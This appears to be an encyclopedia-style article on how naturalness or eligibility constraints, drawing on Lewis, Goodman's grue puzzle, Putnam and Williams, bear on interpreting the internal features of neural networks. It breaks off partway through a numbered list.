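# Naturalness and eligibility constraints on interpreting the concepts of neural networks

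## What is it to interpret a neural network's concept?

Naturalness constraints, also called eligibility constraints, are proposed rules for choosing among interpretations of a mind, a language or a machine. An interpretation assigns contents, for example by taking a brain state to be a belief that it will rain, a word to refer to cats, or a pattern inside a computer program to stand for the colour green. Any body of evidence fits a great many interpretations, most of them bizarre. In *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), the American philosopher David Lewis proposed that some contents are better candidates than others because they are more natural, meaning roughly that they mark real similarities among things. Lewis was writing about people, but researchers who study neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples instead of following hand-written rules, face much the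 same problem when they decide what a network's internal states stand for.

Suppose researchers find a pattern in the internal activity of an image classifier, a network that sorts photographs by what they show. The pattern appears when a photograph shows something green but not when it shows something red or blue, so they label it "green". But the pattern also fits "grue", a word the philosopher Nelson Goodman invented for a puzzle about induction. A thing is grue if it is green and first observed before a time T, or blue and not first observed before T. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (Ramidi and Scharp, 2026) sets T at the start of 2050. Every object in the tests was first observed before then, so the green objects are all grue and the others are not. The pattern therefore matches both properties equally well in the tests, which raises the question of what determines which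 one it represents.

Waiting until 2050 would count against only this rival, not the one that sets T at 2100. A better objection to the grue reading is that a photograph classifier doesn't track the date, so a newly discovered green thing would produce the pattern in 2051 just as before. This is true, but what triggers a state can differ from what the state represents. A fuel gauge stuck at "full" over an empty tank still represents the tank as full, and is wrong. Someone who reads the pattern as grue can likewise say that the network will make many mistakes from 2050 on. Nobody would believe this, but it is difficult to say what makes it false.

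Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, connected Goodman's puzzle to the discovery that tiny alterations to a picture, invisible to people, can make an image classifier label a panda as a gibbon. Buckner drew on experiments in which networks trained only on such altered images classified ordinary new photographs well. The networks had apparently learned properties that are predictive but that people cannot perceive. Buckner asked whether science should rely on such properties, which is a different question from what a given pattern stands for. Still, the experiments are a reason not to assume that people have a word for whatever a network has learned to detect.

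### What there is to interpret

A neural network performs a long series of arithmetic operations. When it processes a photograph, the pixel values pass through layers of simple units. Each unit computes one number, called its activation, from the numbers in earlier layers, using weights that were adjusted during training. The activations change with every photograph, but the weights stay fixed once training is over. A layer of a thousand units therefore produces a list of a thousand activations for each photograph, which we can picture as an arrow in a thousand-dimensional space.

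A feature, as the term is used here, is a pattern in the activations that might carry content. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) finds that researchers use the word more loosely, for single units, directions in activation space and components of larger circuits, and attributes this to real disagreement about the right level of analysis. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, uses it for any representation in a model that corresponds to a human-interpretable concept. That definition assumes what is in dispute here, which is whether the classifier's pattern corresponds to a concept like green. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) borrows a clearer distinction from philosophers, between the vehicle of a representation (the internal signal) and its content (what the signal represents). In these terms, a feature is a possible vehicle.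 According to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), many researchers informally work on the assumption that networks store the values of meaningful variables in their activations.

Single units make poor features, since many of them respond to several unrelated things; Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, mentions one that mixes cats with cars. So researchers often look for linear directions instead. A direction is a fixed list of numbers **v**, one for each unit, and the score of an activation list **a** along it is

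v₁a₁ + v₂a₂ + … + vₙaₙ.

In a layer of two units with **v** = (0.6, 0.8), the activations (5, 0) score 3 and the activations (0, 5) score 4, while (4, −3) scores 0 although both units are active. If the score rises and falls with the amount of green in the photograph, the direction may stand for green.

Researchers can find such a direction by training a probe, a small model that reads a given piece of information from the activations. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers uses the example of cats. Researchers collect the activations produced by pictures of cats and by other pictures, then train a classifier, usually a linear one, to tell them apart. If the classifier does well, the activations contain information about cats. But if researchers train one probe for green and another for grue, every picture gets the same label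 in both cases, so the two probes are the same apart from chance variation. Their accuracy therefore gives no reason to prefer one label over the other. Räz makes the general point that when a method specifies a concept through a set of instances, those instances underdetermine the concept's meaning.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained without labels, that represents each list of activations as a combination of a few features from a very large learned dictionary. Researchers train it to reconstruct the original list from those few features. Chalmers describes the best-known case, a 2024 study of Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet. The largest dictionary had 34 million entries, of which only about a hundred were active at a time, and just under half seemed interpretable. One entry became active for text and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, though other bridges could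 activate it too. When the researchers amplified it, the model talked obsessively about the Golden Gate Bridge. Someone (in that study, largely Claude itself) still has to examine what activates an entry and name it. An entry that became active for every green thing would also have become active for every grue thing, so whoever named it would face the same choice between "green" and "grue".

### Karl

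Lewis posed the general problem of interpretation a decade before he wrote about natural properties. In *Radical Interpretation*, Lewis (1974) imagines that we know everything about a man named Karl as a physical system, including the masses and charges of his particles and what causes what inside him, but nothing about his mind. We are to use these facts to "solve for the rest": what Karl believes, what he desires and what his words mean.

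Lewis's solution was a set of six principles, which he regarded as common-sense platitudes about how people's beliefs, desires and meanings relate to what they sense and do. An assignment of contents to Karl is good to the degree that it conforms to these principles. In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), Lewis added that the best scheme of interpretation is correct because it is best, not because it matches some further fact about Karl. This is interpretationism, the view that a system's states have the contents that the best interpretation assigns to them. Lewis held that if several schemes tie for best, Karl's attitudes are indeterminate to the extent that the schemes disagree. On this view, if green and grue tie as interpretations of the classifier's feature, there is no fact about which of them the feature stands for.

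Lewis applied the idea to machines as well as people. His example in the postscripts is a pocket calculator, the Texas Instruments 58C, in which a certain hardware state is the state of having the number 6099241494 in register 17. The state has that content because of its causal role in calculators of that type. If a manufacturing defect prevents the state from playing its usual role in one calculator, it still has that content there, because the best scheme for the whole type assigns it. An interpretationist can therefore allow for error in a machine, so we can't dismiss the grue reading just because it implies that the classifier makes errors after 2050.

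Chalmers adapts radical interpretation to AI. Davidson, whose work prompted Lewis's paper, restricted the interpreter to facts about behaviour, while Lewis allowed all the physical facts. Chalmers's "computational interpretation" starts from the computational facts about a system, plus relevant facts about its environment. For a neural network, the computational facts are its structure, weights, activations, inputs and outputs, and history. The interpreter's task is to work out the system's propositional attitudes from these facts. Propositional attitudes are attitudes such as belief, desire or degree of confidence towards propositions such as *it is hot outside*. Lewis meant his version as a thought experiment, and nobody has anything close to complete physical knowledge of a human being. Researchers can know nearly all the algorithmic facts about a network, so for them interpretation is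 closer to a practical task.

Chalmers stresses that interpreting a system's concepts is a smaller task than interpreting its attitudes. If we find from a system's activations that the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active, the system could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even if we knew the complete proposition, the system could be aiming at it, taking it to be true, or merely supposing it. Working out what the classifier's green feature stands for is a matter of interpreting concepts. But on a standard view propositions are made up of concepts, so a mistake about a concept leads to mistakes about the attitudes that involve it. If the feature stands for grue, then every belief-like or goal-like state that contains it is also about grue things.

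### Fit, charity and eligibility

Fit is how well an interpretation matches the evidence about the system, namely its inputs, its behaviour and the sentences it accepts. For example, Lewis says in *New Work for a Theory of Universals* that a state interpreted as an intention to raise one's hand should typically cause the hand to go up. Similarly, "red" is a bad interpretation of the classifier's feature because the feature is inactive for red things, while "green" and "grue" fit equally well. In *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility*, J. R. G. Williams describes a minimal account of language on which an interpretation only has to fit to be correct. Lewis came to think that fit alone allows far too many interpretations of both minds and languages.

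Charity is the principle that, other things equal, an interpretation is better if it makes the system more reasonable. For Lewis, a charitable interpreter still attributes errors to Karl if his evidence was misleading and anyone in his place would have made them. Suppose Karl looks after his health. We could interpret him as wanting a long life or, to take Lewis's later example, as wanting a long life unless he was born on a Monday, in which case he wants a life lasting an even number of weeks. Charity favours the first interpretation. It is less obvious how charity applies to an image classifier, because it is unclear what it would mean for one of its features to be reasonable.

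A property is natural, in the sense used here, if it marks real similarity among its instances, as green does and grue does not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties* gives the example that being electrically charged is more natural than being electrically charged and not part of a fish. Those who use the notion hold that such differences come in degrees and would exist even if no intelligent life did. Others doubt that there is any such objective ranking. The greater complexity of "grue", whose definition contains an "or" and a date, cannot show by itself that green is more natural, because complexity of definition depends on which words one starts with. Goodman made this point with a partner word, "bleen", for things that are blue and first observed before T, or green and not first observed before T. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would need a date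 to define green, as grue if first observed before T and bleen otherwise. How else to measure naturalness is a large part of the dispute.

An interpretation's eligibility is how well the naturalness of the contents it assigns suits it to be correct, apart from its fit. Of two interpretations of the classifier that fit equally well, the one that assigns green is more eligible than the one that assigns grue. A less eligible interpretation can still be correct. Lewis notes that we can refer to grueness, as he does himself, and a network could also have a grue-like concept. For example, a classifier might receive each photograph along with the date on which someone first observed the object, and its trainers might reward it for grouping green things first observed before some date with blue things first observed after it. A feature that responded to this grouping would fit a grue-like content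 much better than green, and the better fit could outweigh the lower eligibility.

### What makes it so, and how to find out

We can ask what makes a classifier's feature stand for green, or how a researcher could find out that it does. Lewis asked the first kind of question about Karl's beliefs, "how do the facts determine these facts?", and warned that he was not asking how anyone could discover what Karl believes. The interpreter who knows all of physics was only a way to dramatise his question. A researcher with limited time and a few thousand test images has to answer the second kind of question.

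A naturalness constraint could answer either question. As an account of what makes an interpretation correct, it implies that the feature stands for green partly *because* green is the more natural property. As advice to investigators, the constraint is to try natural contents first, because networks tend to end up with them. This advice relies on an assumption about how networks learn, so it needs evidence, and it can fail for a particular network even if it is sound for most. The account of correctness doesn't rely on that assumption, since it makes naturalness part of what it is for an interpretation to be correct. A person could accept one and reject the other. Someone who thinks objective naturalness is a myth may still find that guessing "green" before "grue" saves time, and a follower of Lewis may doubt that anyone can tell which of a network's candidate contents is the most natural.

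Neither question requires us to decide whether the network has a mind. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, point out that interpretationism does not require consciousness or intelligence even for beliefs and desires; it requires only that positing such states explains the system's behaviour well. Those who find that too generous can follow Chalmers and speak of generalised attitudes, models and goals that do not require a mind, or follow Räz, who treats having a concept as a matter of abilities. Williams (2021), in *The Metaphysics of Representation*, describes a simpler case of representation, the metal strip in a thermostat, which bends as the room warms. A given bend represents a given range of temperatures because the strip's function in the device is to bend that way at those temperatures. We can therefore say that a faulty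 strip misrepresents the room's temperature without crediting it with a mind.

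## Why do fit and formal rationality leave bizarre interpretations standing?

The American philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that ties like the one between green and grue arise in any language, however much it can say, because we can reinterpret every name in the language without changing which sentences are true. Lewis and Williams argued that such ties also arise for beliefs and desires, however many the person has, even if we require the person to be formally rational. A formally rational person has degrees of belief that obey the laws of probability, revises them correctly when evidence comes in, and chooses whatever best serves their desires given those beliefs. These requirements don't limit what a person may want, and they barely limit what a person may believe before seeing any evidence.

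### Three cities

Suppose a small language has the names "London", "Sydney" and "Paris", the predicate "is in Europe" and the relation "is north of". We can build a deviant interpretation by making "London" refer to Sydney, "Sydney" to Paris and "Paris" to London. If we changed nothing else, "London is in Europe" would become false, because Sydney is not in Europe. So we also change what the predicate and the relation apply to. If we call each name's new referent the image of its old one, "is in Europe" now applies to the images of London and Paris, which are Sydney and London. Similarly, "is north of" now applies to the images of the pairs it used to apply to.

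| Expression | Ordinary interpretation | Deviant interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| "London" | London | Sydney |
| "Sydney" | Sydney | Paris |
| "Paris" | Paris | London |
| "is in Europe" | London, Paris | Sydney, London |
| "is north of" | London–Paris, London–Sydney, Paris–Sydney | Sydney–London, Sydney–Paris, London–Paris |

"London is in Europe" is still true, since "London" now refers to Sydney, which is on the new list. "Sydney is in Europe" is still false, since "Sydney" now refers to Paris, which is not on the list. "Paris is north of Sydney" is still true, because the pair London–Paris is on the list for "is north of".

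The same happens with every sentence. If a name ordinarily refers to a thing a, it now refers to the image of a, φ(a). A predicate now applies to φ(a) exactly when it used to apply to a. The two changes cancel out, so every simple sentence keeps its truth value. Sentences built with "not", "and" and "or" keep theirs too, because their truth values depend only on those of their parts. "Exactly two of the cities are in Europe" also keeps its truth value, because each city has one image and no two cities share one.

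The two interpretations would still match if the facts were different. On the deviant interpretation, "is in Europe" means something like "is the image of a city in Europe". If London drifted into the Atlantic, Sydney would stop being the image of a city in Europe, and "London is in Europe" would become false on both interpretations. Williams (2007), in *The price of inscrutability*, proves a result of this kind for a formal language rich enough to model much of English.

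This permutation argument needs two premises. The first, which can be proved, is that many assignments of reference deliver the right results for whole sentences. The second is that delivering those results is the only test an interpretation of words has to pass. The second premise is open to dispute, though it has some appeal because we describe the world with whole sentences. The argument also depends on what we take the right results to be. *The Inscrutability of Reference* (Williams 2005) lists structured propositions, which have things and properties as their parts, as a setting in which the argument fails. If "London is in Europe" has to express a proposition that contains London itself, an interpretation on which "London" refers to Sydney gets the sentence wrong.

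Davidson accepted that there is no fact of the matter about which city "London" refers to. Everyone should accept some milder indeterminacy, for example over whether a particular rock at the foot of Kilimanjaro is part of the mountain, but there the candidate referents are all mountain-like. Williams argues that the extreme version has unacceptable consequences. A similar construction yields interpretations on which a word's reference changes from one moment to the next. If nothing ruled these out, we could never count on "London" referring to the same thing in an argument's premise and its conclusion, as ordinary reasoning requires.

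### Putnam's argument and "just more theory"

In the permutation argument, true sentences stay true but what they are about changes. Putnam's model-theoretic argument threatens to make truth too easy to achieve. *Lewis on magnetism* emphasises that the puzzle it creates is about the truth of our whole theory of the world, not the reference of single words.

Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, reconstructs the argument starting from an idea about how new words get their meanings. A detective announces that Jack the Ripper did certain things, and from then on the name refers to whoever did them. This works because the rest of the detective's words already have meanings. Lewis uses the name global descriptivism for the view that our whole vocabulary gets its meaning in the same way, so that our words mean whatever would make our total theory of the world true.

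Almost any world can make almost any theory true. Suppose the total theory is that there is exactly one dragon and exactly one knight, and the dragon fears the knight, but the world contains only two pebbles. If we let "dragon" apply to the first pebble, "knight" to the second, and "fears" to the pair in that order, the theory is true. Any consistent theory is satisfied by some structure of objects, and we can copy that structure onto any large enough collection of things, so a theory can fail only if it is inconsistent or needs more things than there are. Putnam concluded that it makes no sense to suppose that an ideal theory, one that passes every possible test, might still be false. Lewis found this conclusion unbelievable. He also observed that the argument doesn't depend on the theory being ideal, so it applies equally well to a silly theory.

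Putnam argued that we can't rule out these interpretations by adding a further condition on what words refer to, because the condition is just more theory. Suppose we require "dragon" to refer to whatever causes us to use the word. This adds a sentence about causes to our total theory, and we can make that sentence true as easily as the others, by choosing suitable pairs of objects for "causes" to apply to. The same argument works against any other condition, including one about naturalness.

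Lewis answers that Putnam has mistaken what a constraint is. The proposal is that a correct interpretation must actually link words to their causes, not just make the sentence "words refer to their causes" true. The pebble interpretation fails this condition however we read "causes". Putnam can then ask what gives the words of this answer their meaning, and he can ask the same about any reply. Lewis grants that a sceptic who argues like this can't lose the debate, but says that "truth is one thing, winning disputations is another". He thinks Putnam's reply is tempting because we imagine that we set the rules of reference by what we say and think. If we did, each rule would indeed be one more sentence in need of interpretation. Lewis's answer seems right to me as a matter of logic, but it shows only that a further constraint is possible, not which one is correct.

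### Swapping worlds

Lewis preferred to start with thought and let it settle what words mean, but he argued that this doesn't avoid the problem. An interpretation of Karl's beliefs and desires can consist of two functions, C and V. C gives his credence (degree of belief) in each possible world before any evidence arrives, and V gives how much he values each world. The interpretation fits if, whatever evidence Karl receives, he does what has the highest expected value according to C and V.

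Weatherson, in *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning*, states Lewis's argument with a function f that swaps worlds in pairs. The two worlds in a pair must be alike in all of Karl's evidence and behaviour. If S is a set of worlds, f(S) is the set of their partners. We then define new credences and values:

C′(f(S)) = C(S) and V′(f(S)) = V(S).

Suppose all emeralds are green in world G and all are grue in world R, so emeralds first observed after date T are green in G and blue in R. Karl will die before T and never see any of these later emeralds. He is deciding whether to leave money for a museum display of emeralds mined after T. On the ordinary interpretation, he has credence 0.9 in G and 0.1 in R, whatever he decides. If he leaves the money, he values a green display at 10 and a blue one at −20. If he leaves nothing, he values the outcome at 0 in both worlds.

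| If Karl leaves the money | C | V | C′ | V′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G: all emeralds are green | 0.9 | 10 | 0.1 | −20 |
| R: all emeralds are grue | 0.1 | −20 | 0.9 | 10 |

The expected value of leaving the money is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−20) = 7 on the ordinary interpretation and 0.1 × (−20) + 0.9 × 10 = 7 on the swapped one. Leaving nothing is still worth 0, so both interpretations explain why Karl leaves the money. On the swapped interpretation, he expects a blue display and wants one. This works only if we swap both his credences and his utilities. If we swapped only the credences, the expected value would be 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × (−20) = −17, and Karl's choice would make no sense.

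Coherence cannot exclude the swapped interpretation, because C′ reassigns the same probabilities to different worlds and they still add up to 1. Learning from evidence cannot exclude it either. If Karl sees another green emerald before T, that evidence holds in both worlds of a pair or in neither, so the two interpretations rule out the same worlds. Means-end rationality requires only that Karl choose the option with the highest expected value, which he does. The objection that nobody with Karl's evidence should expect blue emeralds relies on a requirement about what he believes, which is not part of formal rationality.

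The swap is a more serious problem than the permutation of cities because it changes the circumstances in which Karl's belief about the display is true. The permutation left "London is in Europe" true in the same circumstances as before. The argument assumes that an interpretation only has to rationalise behaviour in light of the evidence, and that it can attribute any prior credences and basic desires.

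### The bubble puzzle

Williams (2016), in *Representational Scepticism*, developed Lewis's brief argument into what he calls the bubble puzzle. An agent's bubble is a part of the world large enough to determine what evidence the agent receives and what the agent does. For someone in a windowless room, the bubble might be the room. Any ordinary world has a twin that contains only a duplicate of the bubble.

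In Williams's example, Karl sees a pile of banknotes on the far end of a seesaw. If he hits the near end, the notes will fly up and he can catch them, so he hits it. We would normally say that he wants to be rich and believes he lives in a world like ours. But we could also say that he believes he lives in a world where things behave normally only within a few hundred miles of him, and that he wants to be rich in a world like that. Both accounts explain why he hits the seesaw.

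Williams generalises this by grouping worlds into cells, so that no possible evidence or action of the agent distinguishes between worlds in the same cell. An ordinary world and its empty twin share a cell. Williams proves that the agent's choices, before and after any evidence, depend only on each cell's total credence and its credence-weighted average value. Credence and value can therefore be redistributed within a cell without changing the agent's choices, as long as that total and average stay the same.

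Suppose that in one cell the ordinary world has credence 0.4 and value 10, while its empty twin has credence 0.1 and value 0. The cell has total credence 0.5 and average value (0.4 × 10 + 0.1 × 0) / 0.5 = 8. If we instead give each world credence 0.25 and value 8, the total and average stay the same. Doing this in every cell gives us an agent who has no opinion about whether anything exists outside the bubble and does not care, but who makes exactly the same choices as the ordinary agent. If correct interpretation only requires rationalising choices, there is no fact about whether you have beliefs about distant stars or are agnostic and indifferent about them.

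Decision theorists have proved that a rich enough set of preferences fixes a person's credences and values, within limits. But the theorems require preferences between nearly arbitrary propositions, and an interpreter who starts from choices doesn't have these, because nobody can choose, for example, whether a fly near Alpha Centauri dies. A more generous view of evidence doesn't solve the problem either. If looking at the night sky gives us evidence about the stars themselves, and not just about how things look, the bubble has to include those stars, but it still ends somewhere.

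A better objection comes from causal decision theory, which Lewis accepted. The proof above uses evidential decision theory, which rates an act by how good the world is likely to be given that one performs it. Causal decision theory instead averages the act's value across hypotheses about the background that the act cannot influence, weighting each by the agent's credence in it. Williams imagines a politician with credence 0.98 that the world is uniform and 0.02 that hellfire surrounds the bubble. On either hypothesis, the politician is as likely to announce a progressive tax as to stay silent. Announcing it is worth 10 in the uniform world and staying silent is worth 0, while both are worth −100 in the hellfire world. The announcement has an expected value of 0.98 × 10 + 0.02 × (−100) = 7.8.

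Lewis allowed any two worlds with the same evidence and behaviour to be swapped. But swapping only the two worlds in which the politician makes the announcement does not preserve expected values, because credence in hellfire rises to 0.5 and the value of announcing falls to 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−100) = −45. Williams repairs the argument by swapping the two background hypotheses completely, including the worlds in which the politician stays silent, which returns the value of announcing to 7.8. The emerald example already has this form, since G and R are swapped whatever Karl decides. The agnostic interpretation, which evens out credence and value in each cell, also gives announcing a value of 7.8. Causal decision theory therefore limits how we can construct deviant interpretations, but still allows them.

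### Do causal links fix content?

Many philosophers would say that all these arguments ignore an obvious fact: our thoughts and words are causally connected to particular things. Jerry Fodor, for example, tried to describe a causal relation between words and objects that simply is reference. On such a view, "London" refers to London because dealings with London, not Sydney, caused us to use the name as we do, which rules out the deviant interpretation of the three cities. Williams (2007), in *Eligibility and Inscrutability*, agrees that the permutation argument has no force against a genuine causal theory, since on such a theory a correct interpretation must do more than get whole sentences right. If Lewis is right about "just more theory", Putnam also has no general way to dismiss the causal theory.

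Causal links do less to separate green from grue because, as Weatherson points out, a speaker who has seen many green emeralds has also seen many grue ones. A causal theorist can answer that the emeralds' greenness, not their grueness, makes people say "green". That is plausible, but it relies on distinguishing causally relevant properties from others, and Lewis thought this distinction itself depends on naturalness. The causal theorist could instead appeal to what speakers would say about a green thing found after T. But someone who reads "green" as grue will count those later uses as mistakes, as with the stuck fuel gauge, so the theorist also needs an account of error that doesn't assume "green" means green.

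Other words have no obvious causal link to what they mean. In a 2015 interview with the blog Imperfect Cognitions, Williams mentions the word "of", along with highly theoretical beliefs that are remote from perception and action. Lewis thought that causal theories work often but not always. He preferred to put the causal link into the description that a speaker associates with a word, so that "beech" refers to whatever trees are the source of the speaker's uses of "beech". This handles many of the same cases, but it can't be the further constraint we need, because the words in the description need interpreting too.

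Williams also asks in the Imperfect Cognitions interview why a theory of reference should appeal to causation at all, beyond the fact that doing so gives the answers we want. He draws an analogy with communities that report lengths as numbers without units. One that measures in metres pairs a certain table with 1, while one that measures in feet pairs it with about 3.3. Each can explain its own pairing in physical terms, but neither pairing is special. In his view, causal theorists have to show that reference defined by causation is not arbitrary in the same way, and so do those who appeal to naturalness.

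The causal reply to the bubble puzzle looks stronger, because it needs causal links only for perception. Williams already grants that perceptual states get their contents from their biological functions, independently of how we interpret beliefs. Chalmers, in *Interpretivism and Inferentialism*, argues that this is enough to solve the puzzle. Suppose perception can represent two things as one metre apart, and thought inherits this content. A person whose bubble extends 100 metres can then chain such distances together to think about an object 200 metres away, and can think about the rest of the scene in terms of colours and shapes. On this view, the agnostic interpretation is wrong because it leaves out the contents that thought inherits from perception. Chalmers's argument assumes that perception has parts that stand for particular properties and relations, and that thought preserves their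 contents, but he notes that versions of these assumptions are widely accepted.

A grue-like rival can still arise within perception. Say that two things are one "schmetre" apart if they are within 100 metres of the observer and one metre apart, or farther away and ten metres apart. If nothing beyond 100 metres ever affected how the perceptual system developed, metres and schmetres fit its history equally well. Yet someone who adds up schmetres to represent longer distances ends up with different thoughts about what lies beyond 100 metres than someone who adds up metres. We would naturally say that the system's function is to detect metres, but every success that metres explain is also a case in which schmetres were present. To prefer metres, a theory of biological function needs some reason to treat them as the better explanation, and an obvious candidate is that they are more natural.

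## How did David Lewis use naturalness to rule bizarre interpretations out?

Lewis proposed that a word refers to what it does partly because of how people use it and partly because of how natural the candidate referents are. He credited the idea to G. H. Merrill, and in *New Work for a Theory of Universals* and *Putnam's Paradox* he combined it with a way of measuring naturalness. Philosophers dispute whether the result was Lewis's own theory of content, but it is the version they usually discuss.

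### Counting connectives

On this proposal, the perfectly natural properties are those of fundamental physics, such as having a certain charge. Any other property is more natural the shorter its shortest definition in terms of the perfectly natural ones. Dorr and Hawthorne, in *Naturalness*, count any expression that gives necessary and sufficient conditions as a definition. Drobňák (2021), in *Lewisian Naturalness and a new Sceptical Challenge*, gives a simplified definition of a hydrogen atom as an electron in orbit around a proton. A full definition would replace "proton" with a description of quarks. The definition of a water molecule is longer, because it has to describe two hydrogen atoms, an oxygen atom and the bonds between them, and the definition of wood is much longer still. Lewis accepted that cats, pencils and puddles have long definitions in terms of physics, but he thought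 that utterly bizarre classes have much longer ones.

A simple way to measure a definition's length is to count the logical connectives "not", "and" and "or". A lower count means a more natural property. Suppose our primitives, the terms we use without defining them, are "green", "blue" and "first observed before T". Green needs no connectives, so it scores 0. Grue is (green **and** first observed before T) **or** (blue **and not** first observed before T), so it scores 4.

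The same measure counts against the deviant interpretation of the three cities, on which "is in Europe" applies to the images of cities in Europe. We define that property by adding a clause about images to the ordinary definition of being in Europe. As Williams points out, the sceptic builds the deviant interpretation out of the ordinary one, so the only description of it that we have is always a little longer. The deviant interpretation fits the accepted sentences equally well but is less eligible.

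Eligibility can also outweigh fit. Before Einstein, people believed that whether two events are simultaneous doesn't depend on the observer's motion. We would normally say that they were talking about simultaneity and were wrong about it, even if we could find some contrived relation that made more of their old beliefs true. Williams (2010), in *Reference magnetism and the reduction of reference*, uses this case to show that Lewis's proposal matches how we already interpret people.

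A property can be perfectly natural and still be hard to refer to. Dorr and Hawthorne discuss exact masses, such as 4.183748 grams. Even if this is a perfectly natural property, so are countless others that differ from it only slightly, and only very precise use of a word could single one out. Lewis's proposal therefore needs both fit and eligibility, but there is no agreed way to weigh them against each other, for example to decide how many more false sentences to accept in exchange for a definition that is one connective shorter.

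### Which language to count in

Goodman's point about "bleen" applies to these scores. If we take "grue" and "bleen" as primitives instead of "green" and "blue", the scores reverse.

| Primitives | Definition of green | Definition of grue |
|---|---|---|
| green, blue, first observed before T | green (score 0) | (green and first observed before T) or (blue and not first observed before T) (score 4) |
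| grue, bleen, first observed before T | (grue and first observed before T) or (bleen and not first observed before T) (score 4) | grue (score 0) |

Even with a more sophisticated measure of length, length of definition can rank properties only if one language is privileged. Dorr and Hawthorne would allow Lewis to count "or" as more complex than "and", or to use the size of the smallest computing machine that prints the definition. But the definition still has to use some vocabulary, and someone who starts from "grue" and "bleen" can apply the same measure and get a different ranking.

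For Lewis, this is a language whose basic predicates stand for the perfectly natural properties. It also needs some logical vocabulary, such as "and", "not", "every" and "is identical to", and we have to restrict that vocabulary as well. If we added a connective "switch", where "switch(p, q, r)" means that q is true if p is, and r is true if p isn't, we could define grue with a single connective, as switch(first observed before T, green, blue). Allowing names for any property we liked would be even worse, because we could then define every property as "has P", where "P" is its name.

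We can still ask why definitions in terms of physics should matter to reference. Williams imagines two theorists, Sensible Sandy and Crazy Cate. Sandy measures naturalness in Lewis's language, while Cate uses a language whose basic predicates stand for the images of physical properties under some permutation. By Cate's measure, the permuted interpretation is more eligible. Sandy can reply that physical properties, unlike their images, are objectively special. But the ancient Romans knew nothing about quarks, so it is odd that quarks should help determine what their words meant. A reasonable response is to judge a theory of reference by its results. If Lewis's theory gives the right referents and its rivals don't, then we have discovered that physics matters to reference.

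### Simple laws and simple interpretations

Williams finds a better motivation for the proposal in Lewis's account of the laws of nature. Lewis thought the laws are whatever follows from the best theory of all the particular facts, meaning the theory that best combines fit, simplicity and informativeness. On his view, no special facts make something a law. Suppose physicists have a theory that correctly predicts the behaviour of every particle. We could add a claim about what atoms would do if they travelled faster than light. Since no atom ever does, the expanded theory fits the facts equally well. But the extra claim makes the theory more complicated and predicts nothing new, so it isn't a law.

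This account faces a version of the grue problem. We could invent a predicate "F" that applies to a thing just when the expanded theory is true. The theory then shrinks to "something is F", which is as simple as a theory can be. Lewis's solution was to compare theories only after writing them out in terms of perfectly natural properties. We then have to replace "F" with its definition, which is at least as long as the theory it was meant to shorten.

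An interpretation is also a theory that fits evidence about a community's sentences. It consists largely of clauses such as "'rock' applies to rocks". If the correct interpretation is the best such theory, it should both fit the evidence and be simple. When we write it in Lewis's privileged language, its simplicity depends on the length of the definitions in its clauses, which eligibility measures. *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility* adds that Lewis already held in 1975 that the correct grammar for a language is the best one, but worried that "best" depended on our own ways of judging grammars. Natural properties gave him a more objective standard.

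The eligibility constraint therefore does more than rule out grue. However, Williams notes that the parallel has an odd consequence. A theory becomes less simple when its subject matter has a more complicated physical make-up. We wouldn't normally say that a theory about dogs became more complicated when physicists discovered that protons consist of quarks.

### Ranking whole interpretations

We can now rank properties, but Lewis needs to rank whole interpretations, each of which assigns properties to many words at once. *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility* shows that a ranking of properties doesn't automatically give us a ranking of interpretations. Suppose a language has only the predicates "rock", "tree" and "human", and that interpretations A, B and C fit its use equally well. The table gives each interpretation's number of connectives for each word. I chose the numbers, but they follow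 Williams's pattern.

| Interpretation | "rock" | "tree" | "human" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 30 | 20 | 55 |
| B | 10 | 10 | 25 | 45 |
| C | 40 | 12 | 8 | 60 |

A assigns more natural properties than B to two of the three words, "rock" and "human". B does better than C on "rock" and "tree", and C does better than A on "tree" and "human". If we prefer whichever interpretation does better on most of the words, we prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, so none of them ranks highest.

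Williams proposes adding up the scores, which makes B the most eligible. Adding them makes sense only if the sizes of the differences are meaningful. Counting connectives gives us such sizes, but some philosophers prefer to take "more natural than" as basic, without analysing it in terms of definitions. They can say that A's content for "rock" is more natural than B's, but not by how much, so they have no scores to add.

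Williams also suggested a comparison with a theorem about voting. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no rule for turning voters' rankings into a group ranking can meet four reasonable-looking conditions at once. The rule must work for every combination of rankings. If all the voters prefer one option to another, the group must too. No single voter may always get their way. And the group's ranking of two options may depend only on how the voters rank those two. In the comparison, the words are the voters and the interpretations are the options. Williams found the second and third conditions plausible here but was unsure about the other two. Perhaps not every combination of rankings can occur, because the facts about naturalness are fixed. Hansen and Morreau later argued that a version of Arrow's theorem is a problem for eligibility. Adding up scores avoids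 the theorem because it uses more information than each word's ranking of the interpretations.

### Reading everyday talk as arithmetic

Even with a privileged language and a rule for adding scores, Lewis can't guarantee that the ordinary interpretation comes out best. The argument against the three-cities interpretation was only that our description of it is longer, and a shorter description might exist. Suppose the universe has two matching halves, so that everything has an exact twin. If we take every name to refer to the twin of its usual referent, we can keep the usual interpretation of every predicate, since twins share their properties. John Hawthorne raised worries of this kind. Williams replied that we also have to interpret words such as "I", and that "the twin of whoever is speaking" takes longer to define than "whoever is speaking".

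Williams has a more serious example, which doesn't start from the ordinary interpretation at all. Like the reading of the dragon and the knight as two pebbles, it assumes global descriptivism, so an interpretation only has to make a community's total theory true. Williams takes this theory to contain everything that people find too obvious to question. Suppose it consists of just two sentences, "something is a dog" and "something is not a dog". We can interpret them in four steps:

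1. Add a named example for each sentence: "Fido is a dog" and "Betsy is not a dog".
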